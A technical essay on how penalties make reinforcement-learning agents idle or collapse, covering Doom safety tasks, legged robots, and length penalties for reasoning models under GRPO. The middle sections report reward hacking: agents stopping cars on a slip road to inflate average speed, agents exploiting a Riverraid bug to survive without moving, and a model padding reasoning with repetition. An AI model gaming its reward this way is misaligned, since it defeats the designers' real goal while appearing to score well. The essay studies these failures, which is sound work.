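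The first row suggests that the agent got stuck in the same way as the vacuum cleaner that wandered aimlessly and then gave up. Picking up everything in sight scores about −15, so an agent that starts out picking things up indiscriminately improves its score by touching less.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the weight in a separate set of runs on the easiest level. In Remedy Rush, weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 gave average rewards of 94.94, 57.04, 18.30 and 0.00, with costs of 50.49, 23.06, 6.03 and 0.03. The agent trained at a weight of 2 was idle and scored −0.06 (reward minus weight times cost), while the agent trained at 0.5 would have scored 10.92 at that weight. The agent trained at a weight of 1 was already too cautious. It scored 12.27, while the one trained at 0.1 would have scored 44.45 at the same weight. A designer who saw only the falling rewards might conclude that the weight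 was too high for the task, but much of the loss came from training's failure to find a better policy.

A weight of 1 had quite different effects in other tasks. In Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent must blow up barrels without hurting bystanders, the cost at the hardest level was 19.79, not far below the 23.72 of the agent that ignored costs. In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and incurs a cost for carrying too many. At the middle level, subtracting the cost raised the reward to 7.59, from 4.24 for the agent that ignored it, probably because an overloaded agent moves slowly. At the hardest level, the agent that subtracted costs again did almost nothing, with a reward of 0.04. The other methods' agents would all have scored below −27 on reward minus cost at that level, so their results don't prove that idling was a mistake. But those agents had no reason to cut their costs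 far below the budget, and Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so that the agent can avoid costs altogether, so a policy of carrying light loads should beat idling.

### When one mistake ends the game

In a stricter version of the six tasks, any violation either ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. On the easiest level of Remedy Rush, the ordinary multiplier method earned a reward of 36.37 with its normal budget and 0.01 in the strict version. The method earned at most 1.15 in five of the six strict tasks. Subtracting costs gave rewards below 0.7 in four of the six.

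Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because severe punishment teaches the agent to avoid risky moves before it has learned which of them are safe. A budget of zero makes the problem worse when a multiplier sets the penalty's weight. The weight falls only when the cost is below the budget, and the cost can't be below zero, so every accident during training raises the weight permanently.

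The exception was Precipice Plunge, in which the agent must climb down into a cave and long falls cause injury. The agent trained with the multiplier method learned to reach the bottom without a damaging fall and scored 194.4, while those trained with the other two methods jumped, hurt themselves and scored less than 40. One likely reason is that the agent gets a reward for every small step down, so after one safe step it can gain from taking another. In Remedy Rush, it has to cross a room full of harmful items to get any reward.

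Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous budget and gradually reducing it to zero, but they leave this untested.

### Caution as a stage of training

In other results from the same tasks, agents became too cautious and then recovered. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where an agent went on the easiest level of Remedy Rush during 100 million steps of training with the multiplier that reacts to trends. At first it wandered and bumped into walls. Then it roamed widely and earned high rewards at a high cost. It next moved less to bring its cost under the limit, then gradually earned more while staying within it. Anyone who stopped training during the cautious stage would have blamed the budget for behaviour that a few million more steps might have corrected.

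On the hardest level, agents have more trouble getting past this stage. An agent trained with the same method directly on that level for 300 million steps earned a reward of 6.65 with a cost of 3.89. When Tomilin and colleagues divided the 300 million steps equally between the three levels, starting with the easiest, the agent earned 18.82 with a cost of 4.90. Training on easier versions of a task first is called a *curriculum*. In Collateral Damage, where the agent fires rockets at moving targets and must spare neutral characters, the curriculum raised the reward from 11.46 to 15.32 with almost no change in cost.

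Both agents faced the same final task with the same budget, so the directly trained one had failed to find a much better policy. Longer training seems to recover part of the difference, since 500 million steps on the hardest level alone gave a reward of 13.51 in the main comparison. But the size of the gain may not be typical, because Tomilin and colleagues picked these two tasks for the large gaps between their levels.

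### Robots that stand still or fall over

Designers of walking robots want smooth, economical movement, so they penalise things like joint torque and sudden changes of direction. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes what can go wrong with a four-legged robot that earns reward for following a commanded speed. The robot may ignore the command and stand still, because standing still does well on several penalties at once. The remedy is to phase the penalties in:

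r = r_speed − k × r_penalties,

where k starts at 0 and slowly rises to 1. The robot first learns to follow the command in any way it can, and then refines its gait as the penalties grow.

The reward function ends up the same as it would have been without the schedule, but by then the robot can already walk. If walking scores higher than standing at k = 1, the schedule has got the robot past a local optimum. If standing scores higher, the robot may stop again as k rises, or keep walking only because training doesn't find the better-scoring policy. Even if the robot walks, the designer should know which behavior scores higher, because further training could make the robot stop if standing does.

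*RMA* (2021) reports that another four-legged robot "learns to fall because of the penalty terms" when all the reward terms are at full strength. Falling probably spared it further penalties, as leaving the building did for the key-searching robot. Here too, training starts with a small multiplier on the penalties.

One way to remove that incentive is to penalize the fall itself. *MPC-Injection* (2026) lists a penalty of 10 for ending the episode early and a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on squared joint acceleration. Even with so small a weight, a joint that accelerates at 1,000 radians per second squared incurs a penalty of 0.3 points, because its squared acceleration is a million. Designers can also raise any negative total reward for a step to zero, so that staying upright never scores worse than falling. However, the robot then gains nothing by improving a terrible step to a merely bad one, because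 both score zero.

A robot can also be idle for only part of an episode. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot given a fixed time to reach a target learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The designers wanted it to use all the available time or to wait at the target, so they added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. They also rewarded exploration, but only for the first few training iterations, so that the reward wouldn't affect the final behaviour.

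### An energy penalty that produces walking

Energy penalties can also improve the way a robot moves. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with a simple reward and no programmed gaits. The robot lost 20 points for each metre per second by which it missed its target speed, smaller amounts for drifting sideways and turning, and 0.04 times the mechanical power of its motors. It gained a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed at every time step.

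The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce, a gait similar to a gallop, at 1.5. Walking took 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a standard controller with a programmed gait. At the highest speed, the advantage almost disappeared (90.7 against 93.9). All three gaits also worked on a physical robot. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, the simulated robot tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors.

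The reward formula helps explain why the robot didn't learn to stand still. A stationary robot scores 0, because it does no mechanical work and its penalty for missing the target speed exactly cancels the survival bonus. A robot moving at the target speed keeps the whole bonus and loses points only for the energy it uses. When trotting, the robot averaged 0.97 metres per second and used 41.2 units of energy per metre. If those units are joules, the motors deliver about 40 watts, for an energy penalty of 1.6 points per step, while the bonus minus the penalty for missing the target speed is 16.6. Ignoring sideways drift and variation within each stride, the energy weight would have to be about ten times higher before standing still scored better than trotting, and five or six times higher before it scored better than the bouncing gait.

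Even with this margin, the robot first learned to stand still, at around epoch 500 of 15,000, and only then started to move. Someone who inspected it around epoch 500 would have seen the behaviour that worries designers.

The energy penalty was not enough by itself to produce good gaits. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, and good gaits appeared only when the simulated ground was slightly uneven. A single policy trained on all speeds at once learned to walk and trot but not to bounce. Fu and colleagues solved this by training a separate policy for each of three speeds and then using those policies to train a combined one.

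A designer can also make doing nothing less harmful. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) starts from a robot that already has walking motions learned on flat ground and trains a second policy to correct them, with a penalty on large corrections. A robot that makes no corrections still walks. Policies trained with six penalty weights between 0 and 100 all did well on nearly flat terrain, but weights above 10 hurt performance on higher steps and steeper slopes. Someone who tested the robot only on flat ground would therefore not notice that a weight was too high. Weights below 0.001 led to irregular gaits. The workable range of 0.001 to 10 is still far wider than the one Roy and colleagues found with several penalties.

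### Stopping for other reasons

An agent may stop even when its reward contains no penalty for moving. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a motorway where a trained policy controls cars joining from a slip road. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep their speed. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the cars on the slip road never merged.

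This case is reward hacking, but we can learn little about penalties from it. The reward measured speed when the goal was to shorten journeys, and reducing a penalty weight would not correct that. The case is still useful for diagnosis. Idleness appeared here as the networks became *more* capable, while the agents in Remedy Rush idled because they had missed a better policy. More training or a larger network might help the Remedy Rush agents, but it would make the problem worse here.

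Pan and colleagues also tested an actual penalty, in the Atari game Riverraid. The agent flies a plane, and they rewarded it for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. They took the game's own score, which includes points for destroying enemies, as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but still scored well, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. The shooting penalty did no harm as long as surviving required skill, but some agents found a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock keeps running. A plane that never moves can survive without firing, so these agents did very well on the reward the researchers had written.

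### Changing the shape of the penalty

Recent methods try to keep agents within a budget without making them too cautious. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IP3O. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, so that x is negative when the agent is under budget. The penalty is a weight η times

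- x, if x is zero or more;
- α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative.

Above the budget, this is an ordinary penalty. Below it, the agent earns a bonus for leaving some of the budget unused, but the bonus levels off and never exceeds αη. The bonus is meant to turn the agent away from the limit before it goes over. Hazra and colleagues cap the bonus because an agent that kept earning more by being careful might never reach its goal.

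The warehouse robot idles under an ordinary penalty of 4 points per bump. Under IP3O with a budget of 2 bumps, η = 4 and α = 0.5, idling earns a bonus of just under 2 points. Careful driving earns 6 points, so the robot keeps driving.

Hazra and colleagues state that this penalty has the same solution as the constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per unit of cost and has a budget of 2 units. It should use the whole budget, and the correct multiplier is 1. With η = 2 and α = 1, however, it scores best at a cost of about 1.3, because beyond that point it loses more bonus than it gains in reward. The cap limits over-caution but doesn't remove it, and a smaller α reduces it further.

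Hazra and colleagues set α separately for each of three families of simulated robot tasks. On running tasks, IP3O generally had higher returns than the other methods that kept to the limit. On another family, which includes driving in circles near a boundary, it kept unsafe behavior low but gave up a little reward. When they lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two running robots, rewards rose but the robots broke the limit more often, so a designer still has to choose how much reward to give up for caution.

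CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, corrects only overruns and so gives no such bonus. It scales the correction to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy. The effective penalty weight is

λ + α × excess cost / ‖∇g‖²,

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and α here sets how strongly the method corrects. If a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot, the correction is gentle, which makes it less likely that the agent will overshoot into needless caution.

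The experiments compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal, where a simple robot drives to targets and avoids hazards, CSPO had a return of 23.79 at a cost of 23.7. A method with an ordinary multiplier had a return of 21.78 at a cost of 22.0, but the uncertainty ranges of the two returns overlap. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, CSPO had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while a method whose multiplier reacts to trends had a return of 2,798 at a cost of 24.2. Unused budget doesn't fully explain CSPO's lower return, because another method had a return of 2,749 at a cost of 15.3.

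Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long agents took to get back to the limit after exceeding it. HalfCheetah agents took an average of 4.2 training epochs where the cost was least sensitive to the policy and 7.5 where it was most sensitive, and they lost no return in either case. This is evidence of smoother recovery, but neither they nor Hazra and colleagues report how often an agent stood still, which an average return can hide.

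The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues found that the multiplier that reacts to trends was arguably the best method in the Doom tasks, but in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison its return on PointGoal was only 6.36, about a quarter of CSPO's. A good result on one set of simulated tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method will prevent idleness on another, let alone on a physical machine. Tomilin and colleagues warn that an agent that excels in their simplified game would be nowhere near ready for real driving. Their tasks also guarantee that the agent can earn rewards without incurring costs. Nothing guarantees this on a real road or in a real warehouse, where a robot that stands still may have no better option.

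## How length penalties make reasoning models collapse

A language model can do too little by answering without working anything out. *Reasoning models* write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before their final answer. Developers train them on questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. In the simplest scheme, a correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. A length penalty applies to the number of tokens. The null policy is to leave the answer blank, and guessing without any reasoning takes only a few more tokens.

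Under that scheme a correct answer of 50 tokens earns as much as one of 2,000, and answers tend to grow. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes answers becoming much longer during training. The extra length improved results but made the model expensive to train and run, and people often dislike overlong reasoning. Growth can also ruin a training run. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained two models that could write at most about 16,000 tokens. The models' chains of thought grew until many hit the limit before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell, at times almost to zero.

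### Rewards for short answers

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes most length rewards as a reward for accuracy plus a weighted reward for brevity. They differ most in how they treat wrong answers. In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the answer's length in tokens, and L is the maximum length.

A *uniform penalty* charges every token the same price:

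r = c − 0.3ℓ/L.

An answer that uses the whole limit loses 0.3 points. Suppose a model solves a hard question one time in five, and only when it reasons up to the limit. It then averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 points by reasoning and 0 by leaving the answer blank, so its best policy is to leave it blank. The warehouse robot behaved the same way when it worked the clear shifts and stood still on the cluttered ones.

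The reward in *Kimi k1.5* compares each answer with the others that the model wrote to the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest)/(longest − shortest).

Here λ is a reward for one answer, not the penalty weight of earlier sections. A correct answer receives λ, and a wrong one receives the lower of λ and 0. The training program multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. The shortest correct answer can gain 0.5 before weighting, while a wrong answer can avoid a loss by being short but never gains anything. Because the formula uses only relative length, a gap of 30 tokens between the shortest and longest answers has the same effect as a gap of 3,000. Moonshot's researchers found that the penalty could slow early training, so they added it only after an initial phase.

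Yeo and colleagues designed the *cosine reward* to keep length stable. Correct answers earn more if they are short, but wrong answers lose more if they are short, which gives the model a reason to think longer about questions it is getting wrong. Between the two extremes the reward follows half a cosine wave:

r(ℓ) = r_L + ½(r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πℓ/L)),

where r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L the reward at the limit. Correct and wrong answers have separate values of both, and an answer that hits the limit gets a fixed penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, this kept length and accuracy steadier than the plain reward did. With enough training, though, the model began to pad its reasoning on hard questions with repetition, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repeated phrases.

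A *correct-only bonus* ignores the length of wrong answers:

r = c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ/L).

A correct answer earns between 1 and 1.3 points, and a wrong one earns nothing at any length.

| Reward | Effect of shortening a correct answer | Effect of shortening a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | raises the reward | raises the reward |
| Kimi k1.5 | raises the reward | raises the reward, up to a ceiling of 0 |
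| Cosine | raises the reward | lowers the reward |
| Correct-only bonus | raises the reward | none |

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works in four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16.
2. The reward formula gives each answer a reward rᵢ.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from rᵢ and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. This gives the answer's *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation).
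4. An update makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more likely and those of answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a group has four answers, the limit is 8,000 tokens, and the reward is the uniform penalty.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.925 | +1.07 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.850 | +0.92 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.075 | −0.92 |
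| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.150 | −1.07 |

In a group like this, getting the answer right raises its advantage by about 2, while halving its length raises it by 0.15. Correctness therefore matters far more than length, as the designer intended.

GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so if they all earn the same reward, whether high or low, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small model trained to write summaries of 20 characters, with a reward that depended only on length. Its answers grew instead of shrinking, until it was filling the available space with random numbers. All eight answers in each group then had the same length, so every advantage was zero and training stalled at a very poor reward.

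### Length collapse and training collapse

Wang and colleagues put the Kimi and cosine rewards into GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 31,000 math problems. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on four other benchmarks. The last row of the table shows the results for their own method.

| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Tokens |
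|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.2% | 536 | 39.3% | 745 |
| Cosine | 63.4% | 291 | 33.7% | 463 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 66.4% | 302 | 35.9% | 424 |
| Conciseness score for correct answers | 76.0% | 398 | 42.5% | 597 |

The cosine run is their example of length collapse, where the reward rises as the answers shrink. Training collapse, where reward and answer length both fall, occurred with ALP, a method that adjusts the penalty weight to the question's difficulty.

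Training collapse is a failure of training, although ALP's changing weights make its falling reward slightly weaker evidence of this. Length collapse looks more like a degenerate minimum, but the short answers may not have been the best policy under the written formula. The model trained on correctness alone got 14.8 per cent more of the MATH-500 questions right, so for the short answers to score higher, saving 245 tokens would have to add more than 0.148 points per question. The cosine curve is nearly flat at its short end. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, cutting an answer from 536 tokens to 291 would raise the reward by only about 3 per cent of the difference between r_0 and r_L. Unless that difference were very large, the longer answers would score higher, and the run would be a training failure even though its reward curve looked healthy.

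The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more extreme. The model trained on correctness alone scored 28.8 per cent on MATH-500 with 599 tokens. With the cosine reward, it scored 10.0 per cent with about 10 tokens, only enough for a final answer. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it scored 25.8 per cent, about what guessing would give. The cosine reward is supposed to punish short wrong answers most, so a model that gets nine out of ten questions wrong with ten-token answers should receive a very low reward. Either training failed badly or the program used a different formula. The second is a real possibility because the function that Wang and colleagues print, read with the labels of Yeo and colleagues, swaps the rewards for the shortest and longest answers.

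Wang and colleagues illustrate length collapse with a simple inequality that the cosine-trained model solved correctly without showing any working. They see this as rote memorisation, but one easy question can't establish that, because a model may be able to solve it without writing anything down. The lower accuracy on whole benchmarks is better evidence of harm, although those results are mixed. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.3 per cent with 88 tokens when trained with the Kimi reward, and 29.8 per cent with 628 tokens when trained on correctness alone.

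Their remedy uses a separate model to rate how concise a solution is, based on repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length. The training program multiplies this rating by the reward for correctness, so a wrong answer gets no reward however concise it is. When they added the rating to the reward instead, accuracy on their validation questions fell by 9.8 per cent. Nothing else changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that rewarding brevity in wrong answers lowers accuracy.

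Other researchers have seen milder losses. *Step-GRPO* (2026) reports that a fixed token penalty lowered accuracy from about 0.82 to 0.74 as answers got shorter, while its own method cut length from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 with no loss of accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on total length shortened answers faster at first but left accuracy noticeably lower than the paper's own method did. Both papers use the simple penalty as a baseline to beat, so the researchers had little reason to tune it carefully.

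A length penalty can also be part of a method that works. Moonshot used one, along with techniques such as averaging the weights of two models, to produce short-answer versions of its model. *Kimi k1.5* reports that their best score on MATH-500 was 94.6 per cent, against 96.2 for the long-answer model. The gap was much larger on AIME 2024, a harder competition, where the scores were 60.8 and 77.5.

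### A controlled comparison on one small model

Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic test of which rewards cause collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, under 11 reward configurations on about 15,000 mathematics problems. Each run used groups of 16 answers, a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens and 1,200 training steps. The table gives MATH-500 results from the end of training unless otherwise noted.

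| Training reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only, step 1,000 | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Uniform penalty, step 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Uniform penalty | 68.0% | 561 |
| Correct-only bonus, one seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Correct-only bonus, another seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| Same bonus, length term of weight 0.01 on wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |
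| Same bonus, weight 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| Same bonus, weight 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Training on correctness alone shortened the answers by 26 per cent without reducing accuracy. With the uniform penalty, the model had reached a good compromise between length and accuracy by step 400, but lost it as training continued.

We know the formula for the uniform penalty and the limit, so we can check whether the collapsed model at least scored well on its own training objective. The next table shows the scores we get by applying c − 0.3ℓ/L to the published accuracies and token counts. These scores are approximate because the tests allowed longer answers than training did and the token counts include the final response as well as the reasoning.

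| Benchmark | Original model | Uniform penalty, step 400 | Uniform penalty, step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| MATH-Hard | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.07 |

On MATH-500 and MATH-Hard, the final model scores worse than both the model at step 400 and the original. Training therefore moved away from a better policy, which a degenerate minimum can't explain. On OlympiadBench, which is harder, the short answers and the longer ones tie. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four, the final model got none of the 30 questions right but still has the best score in its row, because its wrong answers were short and incurred little penalty. The uniform penalty therefore favours giving up over long reasoning on very hard questions, but it doesn't favour the short answers the model gave on the easier ones. The model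 may have learned to be brief on hard questions and then done the same on questions where reasoning would have improved its score.

Under the correct-only bonus, a model with 59.6 per cent accuracy can earn at most 0.596 × 1.3, or about 0.77 points per question, even if its answers have zero length. The original model earns 0.888 from accuracy alone, before any bonus. The seed that collapsed had therefore moved to a policy that scores worse on the objective as written.

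### Does charging for wrong answers cause the collapse?

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to length penalties on wrong answers. They report that all eight methods that put a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six that rewarded only correct answers or used a simple threshold. These counts add up to 14, although the paper describes 11 configurations. They argue that in a group with both correct and wrong answers, the penalty makes the wrong ones slightly shorter at every update, which adds up over the run. In a group with only wrong answers, in their account, the advantages grow without limit as the answers become similar in length, and the resulting updates push the model towards producing no output.

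The printed reward formulas don't fit this account. The analysis assumes that a wrong answer earns −βℓ, where β is the penalty weight, so shorter wrong answers score higher. But in the runs with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the formula for a wrong answer is

r = −β(1 − ℓ/L),

which is −β for an empty answer and 0 for one that reaches the limit. It favours *longer* wrong answers, as the cosine reward does. If the program used this formula, the explanation has the direction of the pressure backwards. If the program used the opposite sign, the formula is a misprint.

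The timing of the collapses is weak evidence that the printed formula is right. The collapse began at step 600 with a weight of 0.01, at step 800 with 0.05, and at step 1,000 with 0.10. A larger penalty on short wrong answers should delay the collapse, as it did here, while a larger penalty on long ones should hasten it. But each weight was run only once, so the order could be luck.

Two other collapsed methods raise the same difficulty. In the version of GRPO-LEAD that Lee and colleagues print, every wrong answer gets −1 whatever its length, yet the model ended at 55.8 per cent accuracy and 1,005 tokens. ReCut, as printed, gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which again favours long wrong answers, yet it ended at 65.6 per cent and 943 tokens. Among the collapsed methods with printed formulas, only the uniform penalty clearly scores long wrong answers lower than short ones, but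 all of them reward short correct answers.

The run with a weight of 0.01 also closely resembles the correct-only seed that collapsed. At step 400, both had an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, with 2,879 and 2,778 tokens respectively. At step 800, their accuracies were 65.4 and 67.8 per cent, with 1,005 and 970 tokens. The penalty on wrong answers may therefore have made no difference, although Lee and colleagues conclude that even a tiny one triggers collapse. At that weight, an extra 1,000 tokens in a wrong answer in a mixed group would change its advantage by only about 0.003, compared with about 0.08 for the same difference between correct answers. One of the two correct-only seeds also collapsed without the penalty. If each run had an even chance of collapsing and the penalty had no effect, three out of three runs would collapse one time in eight.

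The claim about unlimited advantages is a mathematical error. With two answers whose rewards differ by d, each reward is d/2 from the average and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the advantages are exactly +1 and −1 however small d becomes. The published proof lets the standard deviation shrink while holding the difference between the answers fixed, which can't happen in a group of two. In a group of G answers no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for a group of 16. (The exact bound depends slightly on how the program calculates the standard deviation.)

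The training logs also don't support the idea that explosive updates cause the collapse. Lee and colleagues found that in the runs that collapsed, the share of groups whose rewards were all the same rose above 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Such groups have zero advantages, so their rewards produce no update. This share stayed below 0.35 in the stable runs, so it may still be a useful early warning.

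### When the penalty weight cancels

One part of the explanation still holds, and it doesn't require unlimited advantages. When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty weight. For example, if four wrong answers have lengths of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, and each earns −βℓ, where β is the penalty weight and ℓ is the length, then β cancels out of their advantages.

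| Length | Distance of reward from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +15β | +1.34 |
| 1,010 | +5β | +0.45 |
| 1,020 | −5β | −0.45 |
| 1,030 | −15β | −1.34 |

The standard deviation is about 11.2β, so β appears in both the numerator and denominator of each advantage and cancels. Cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.01 therefore leaves the advantages in this group exactly the same. The shortest and longest answers differ by only 30 tokens, but their advantages differ by 2.68, more than the difference between right and wrong answers in the earlier mixed group. The weight also cancels with the printed formula, −β(1 − ℓ/L), but the signs reverse and the longest answer gets +1.34.

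In practice the cancellation isn't quite complete, because programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, a limit of 8,192 tokens and a weight of 0.01, the largest advantage in the example drops from 1.34 to about 0.16. But the constant has little effect when answers differ by hundreds of tokens or more, as wrong answers to a hard question usually do.

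Groups with no correct answer are common only on very hard questions. In groups of 16 answers, if each answer has a 20 per cent chance of being correct, about 2.8 per cent of groups contain no correct answer. If the chance is 5 per cent, 44 per cent of groups contain none.

The same cancellation happens when every answer is *correct*, which is far more common in a model that already gets most questions right. If the model solves a question 98 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of its groups of 16 answers contain only correct ones. Under a correct-only bonus, the rewards in such a group differ only because the answers differ in length, so the advantages depend only on length and the weight of the bonus cancels out. Every easy question then pushes the model towards brevity at full strength. Once the answers become too short to be reliable, wrong ones appear in the group and correctness affects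 the advantages again, but by then the model may also have become too brief on harder questions.

This would explain why limiting the bonus to correct answers doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues also trace the failed seed to overcompressed correct answers, though their explanation again relies on unlimited advantages. Neither explanation accounts for why one seed collapsed and the other didn't, and two runs are too few to estimate how often collapse happens.

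If the cancelled weight is the problem, a developer can change the normalisation and keep the penalty. The training method in *Kimi k1.5* subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so a small weight stays small. Wang and colleagues tested the Kimi reward inside GRPO, where the division makes it much stronger in groups that are all correct or all wrong, so their result doesn't test Moonshot's recipe. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of the software that Lee and colleagues used, describes a setting that turns the division off. It warns that the size of each update then depends on the scale of the rewards. Another setting divides by the spread of the whole batch of questions, so a group of near-identical answers is no longer scaled by its own small spread.

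*GDPO* (2026) addresses a related loss of information. In a group of two answers, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2, so ordinary GRPO reinforces an answer that meets one goal as strongly as an answer that meets two. GDPO normalises each kind of reward separately and then adds the results. If the designer applies the length weight after normalising, a weight of 0.01 keeps the length term small even when every answer in the group is wrong. However, a length gap of 30 tokens still counts as much as a gap of 3,000.

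### A bonus that adapts during training

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is called ACOER. It gives wrong answers no length reward, as an earlier method called Short-RL did, and gives a correct answer of length ℓ

r = 1 + α × log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B))/log 6,

where B is a token budget and α the weight of the bonus. Both change during training. The budget is 85 per cent of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens, so it falls as the model becomes more concise. The weight starts at 0.02. It rises by 2 per cent at a time while accuracy holds up and falls by 5 per cent at a time when recent accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points.

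The final model scored 88.4 per cent on MATH-500, close to the original model's 88.8 per cent, and used 62 per cent fewer tokens (2,134). It would score about 0.81 on the uniform-penalty formula, while the model trained on that formula ended at 0.66. The same small model was therefore capable of a far better policy than the one it learned from the uniform penalty.

ACOER cut token use by 79 per cent on the easiest MATH-500 problems with no change in accuracy, and by 53 per cent on the hardest, where accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. This loss doesn't show in the average because accuracy rose slightly on three of the other levels. On AIME 2025 the score rose from 30.0 to 36.7 per cent, but that is a difference of two questions out of 30.

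It is less clear why ACOER worked. Lowering α when accuracy drops has little effect in groups where every answer is correct, because α cancels there, just as β does in all-wrong groups. The printed formula is also undefined for correct answers more than about 2 per cent longer than the recent average, because it would require the logarithm of a negative number, so the program must cap the bonus somehow. If it gives no bonus to any answer over budget, correct answers to hard questions would mostly be exempt from length pressure, since they tend to be longer than average. That could protect accuracy better than adjusting α does, and it would be consistent with the smaller cuts on hard problems.

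The result comes from a single training run of one 1.7-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently and that they couldn't run enough seeds to measure how often each method collapses. Each run took about 48 GPU-hours. Since training with the ordinary correct-only bonus also avoided collapse in one of its two runs, one successful run of ACOER is weak evidence that its adaptive parts prevent collapse.

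## Whether the penalty or the training method is at fault

ACOER changes only the reward in GRPO, on the assumption that a badly designed length penalty causes the collapse. Many researchers share this assumption and look for a better formula, or a better moment to introduce it. Others think the formula matters little and that the usual training method handles length penalties badly. A developer whose model is getting worse needs to know which side is right, because the fix is either a new reward or a better training program.

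### Penalties that apply too early or too widely

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, used ordinary GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct answer of length ℓ earned

r = 1 − 0.2σ(z), where z = (ℓ − mean)/(standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers in the same group. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to 0 for an unusually short answer and close to 1 for an unusually long one. Accuracy began to fall after 40 training steps.

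Their remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the questions in each batch by the share of answers that are correct and applies the length penalty only to the top 20 per cent. On the rest, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 at any length, so the model learns to solve a question before it learns to keep the answer short. The averages in the table cover five benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | Length, relative to the original | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
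|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| Penalty on every question, earlier checkpoint | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| Penalty on every question, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1% | 2,037 |
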